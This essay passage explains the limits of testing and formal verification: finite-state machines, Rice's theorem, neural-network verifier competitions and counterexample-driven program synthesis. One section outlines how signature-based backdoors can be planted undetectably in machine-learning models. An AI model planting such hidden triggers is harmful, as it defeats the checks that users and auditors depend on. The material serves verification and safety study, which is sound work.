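The statistical bound concerns how often a system fails, but it does not identify the system. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and move from one state to another with each input. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but behaves differently in some longer experiment.

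For example, one machine might always output 0, while another counts its inputs and outputs 1 after the thousandth. No experiment of fewer than 1,000 steps can tell them apart. The theorem assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs and knows no limit on the number of states the machine might have. If the tester does know a limit, a long enough experiment can determine whether two machines behave differently. If they do, and each has n states, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will produce different outputs.

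In practice, this limit rarely helps. Ten bits of memory are enough to count to 1,000, and twenty are enough to count to a million. A program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

A tester who can open the machine may see the counter. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that even a tester with full access can miss a deliberately planted backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a person with secret knowledge can trigger. Their more general construction can add a backdoor to any machine-learning model by using digital signatures, which let software confirm who sent a message. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature of the rest. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it works normally.

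This result assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has realistic computing power and can only run the model. Under these assumptions, only the holder of the secret key can produce an input that triggers the backdoor. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary inputs, because they practically never carry a valid signature, but it does not cover inputs that an attacker has designed.

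A tester who can read the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a narrower result for this case, which covers certain training methods that learn from random features of the data. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can detect the backdoor, even if the tester has the architecture, weights and training data. Such a backdoor may still be removable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them.

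These theorems are about what can exist. A random mutation is very unlikely to assemble a working signature scheme, and nothing in them suggests that selection would favour one. The theorems matter to anyone who accepts a finished model from a supplier they don't trust, whether the supplier evolved it or trained it by gradient descent.

### Rice's theorem and particular programs

Proof avoids the limits of testing but has limits of its own. The best known comes from Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

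No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a negative number. If one could, it could also decide whether any program P that prints nothing ever finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs P and then prints −1, since this program prints a negative number exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they finish.

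The theorem rules out only a single method that always gives the right answer for every program. We can still prove things about particular programs, such as that a program that reads a whole number, prints its square and stops never prints a negative number. That proof takes one line. A practical verifier can also answer "unknown" when it finds neither a proof nor a refutation. Tools routinely prove or refute claims about particular programs, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition between such tools.

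Designers can also restrict the search to a language where the theorem does not apply. Logic circuits without loops and neural networks with a fixed number of layers always finish. A model checker can examine every state of the small mutual-exclusion programs that Katz and Peled evolved. For systems like these, a complete verification method exists in principle, but it may take too long to run.

### Why proofs about neural networks are slow

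Many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The simplest way to prove something about such a network is to start with a range of inputs and calculate a range for the result of each step. Suppose the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and x lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1. The bound is too high because the method treats each term separately, and the two terms are never both positive.

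A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is positive, the second term is zero and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the output is again at most 1. But each neuron that could be on or off may require such a split, and N of them can produce 2ᴺ cases.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. All known methods for NP-complete problems can take exponential time, and a fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for the rest. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

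A ReLU network can represent any 3-SAT puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 0 when the example clause is false and 1 when it is true. For each input x between 0 and 1, the network can also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs in this range makes every clause expression 1 and every x − ReLU(2x − 1) expression 0. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

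This is the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Even puzzles encoded this way are not always hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the 13 competing tools settled all 100.

### The networks that verifiers handled in 2026

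The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties concern robustness, meaning that the network must give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines range calculations with splitting. It settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The table shows its results on six of the 24 benchmarks.

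| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| SAT ReLU | encoded logic puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Vision transformers | classifying images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
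| VGG16 | classifying images | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others did not finish. Three tools now settle all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each.

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify, since VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The choice of problems also affects the results, because some VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while the transformer benchmark excludes problems that a basic method could already prove. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the architectures.

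The properties proved are also narrow. A proof about VGG16 covers small changes to one picture and does not show that the network recognises a dog in general. In SafeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The proof covers the small network over a range of such lists, but not the language model. The largest language models tuned with evolution strategies have over 200 times as many parameters as VGG16. Nobody has formally stated most of what people want from them, either.

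Verifiers can also be wrong. Running the network on a false counterexample will usually expose it, but accepting a claimed proof requires trusting the tool. ACT, another entrant, claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer properties. It may be right, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks, and the vision-transformer benchmark contains hardly any false properties that would expose a faulty tool. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

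Finally, a proof covers a mathematical description of the system, which can differ from the real system. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. A counterexample near the boundary can therefore hold in one calculation and fail in another, so the 2026 rules no longer let a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 overturn another tool's proof. The description can also differ much more, as in Thompson's circuit, where the digital model of the chip did not hold and a proof about its logic gates would not have applied to the real device.

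### A solver that supplies the next test

Proof and evolutionary search can also work together. In *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (2017), Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan start from a formal specification and build the set of tests during the run:

1. Genetic programming evolves programs on a small set of tests.
2. When a program passes all of them, a solver, which is a tool for logical and arithmetic problems, looks for any input on which the program breaks the specification.
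3. If the solver finds one, that input becomes a new test and evolution continues.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the program is correct and the run stops.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification requires that the output is at least x, is at least y, and equals one of them. A run might go like this:

| Round | Tests (x, y) | Program that passes them | Counterexample from the solver |
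|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | x | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 1), (0, 1) | if x > 2 then x, else y | (3, 5) |
| 3 | (3, 1), (0, 1), (3, 5) | if x > y then x, else y | none |

The second program passes its two tests by accident, as programs selected from many candidates tend to do. The solver shows this by finding an input on which that program fails. Random tests might take a very long time to find a fault that occurs for only one input in a billion, but a solver can often find it from the program's text. Once the proof succeeds, the result needs no statistical correction for the number of candidates.

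The method also saves computation, because the solver only has to examine programs that have passed every test so far. Katz and Peled instead used their model checker to score candidates throughout the search.

However, someone has to write the formal specification, and a proof won't reveal mistakes in it. If the designer forgot to require that the output equals x or y, the program |x| + |y| would meet the remaining requirements, and a solver could prove it correct. The solver may also run out of time on programs with loops or complicated arithmetic. The designer can still use the counterexamples found so far as tests, but without a proof the selection effect returns.

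### Does the search method matter?

These cases suggest that verifiability depends on a system's form and size, not on how it was found. A verifier receives a finished system and a property, so if evolution and gradient descent arrived at the same weights, it would have the same problem to solve. The counterexample loop doesn't depend on evolution either, since an enumerative synthesiser could supply the candidates.

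There is also direct evidence that a network's form matters even when its behaviour stays the same. A ReLU neuron is stable if it is either on for all inputs in the range or off for all of them, so a verifier does not have to split it. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) is x. The expression ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5 also equals x, but contains two neurons that can switch. In the 2026 competition, the two best tools settled all 120 problems in a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, while a deliberately simple tool settled 52. Ladner and colleagues do not give separate results for the rewritten networks, so these figures don't show how much harder the rewriting made them.

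Another benchmark shows that a network's size can affect how often verification finishes. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 robustness properties of an image network, and it ran out of time on 6.6 per cent. For a wider version of the network, this rose to 14.3 per cent. The wider network classified slightly more images correctly (85.4 per cent compared with 83.5), but α,β-CROWN could certify fewer of its answers. Width made no real difference for two other networks, which were trained to tolerate larger changes to the images. The tool ran out of time on about 1.3 per cent of the properties for both, but their accuracy was only about 57 per cent.

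Those last two networks count against the strong version of the claim, because what the training rewarded probably affected how easy the result was to verify. The properties also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The CORA benchmark follows the same idea, using a single architecture trained on three sets of images with three methods. One is ordinary training. The other two calculate how far the outputs could move over a range of inputs and train the weights to keep the answer correct throughout that range, which is meant to make later verification easier. The published results combine all three methods, so they do not show how much those two methods helped.

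The search method can therefore affect verification through the system it finds. An evolutionary search can reward verifiability too, for example by adding the number of unstable neurons to the fitness as a penalty. Evolution can also work directly with circuits and short programs, which backpropagation cannot easily adjust and verifiers often handle well. In practice, an evolved system is often easier to verify than a gradient-trained one, but this advantage comes from the designer's choice of what to build. None of the competition's benchmarks compares the two methods on the same architecture. A fair test would be to train one set of networks with evolution strategies and another with backpropagation, match their accuracy, and run the same verifier on both.

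### The argument over blind search

Some people in AI safety respond more radically to the limits of testing. They want to design intelligent systems without blindly searching for policies until one passes an evaluation. They argue that such a search produces a system that passes but that nobody understands. A bridge engineer, by contrast, has reasons to expect a bridge to stand before anyone builds it.

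An obvious reply is that an AI system has to search a space of possible ideas to come up with ones its designers have not had. If it learns concepts that nobody put in by hand, part of the system will be opaque to its designers. Suppose that people design a learning system and understand every part of it, and the system then reads a book. What it learns changes how it behaves, and the result is closer to something that a search discovered than to something they designed.

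Defenders of design can accept this by separating two levels of search. At the outer level, people search for an architecture or a learning algorithm, and they could rely on design to find it. At the inner level, the finished system searches for explanations and plans, as any capable system probably must. If people understood the outer level, they would at least know what kind of search the system performs.

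But people can understand a learning algorithm without knowing what the system will learn. Even people who expect to write such an algorithm by hand think that most of the problems of making the system safe would remain, and that an opaque algorithm would make matters worse. In a small-scale example, AutoML-Zero's search produced short learning programs that people could analyse line by line, but the weights that such a program learns from new data still need to be verified separately.

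The objection to blind search is therefore weakest where people can check what the search returns. They can check a grid with 116 ones without understanding how a program found it, and a solver's proof that a program returns the larger of two numbers holds however the program was produced. The objection is much stronger for a policy that must act in an open-ended world, because people have neither a complete specification to verify it against nor a representative set of tests, even if they design the learning algorithm by hand.
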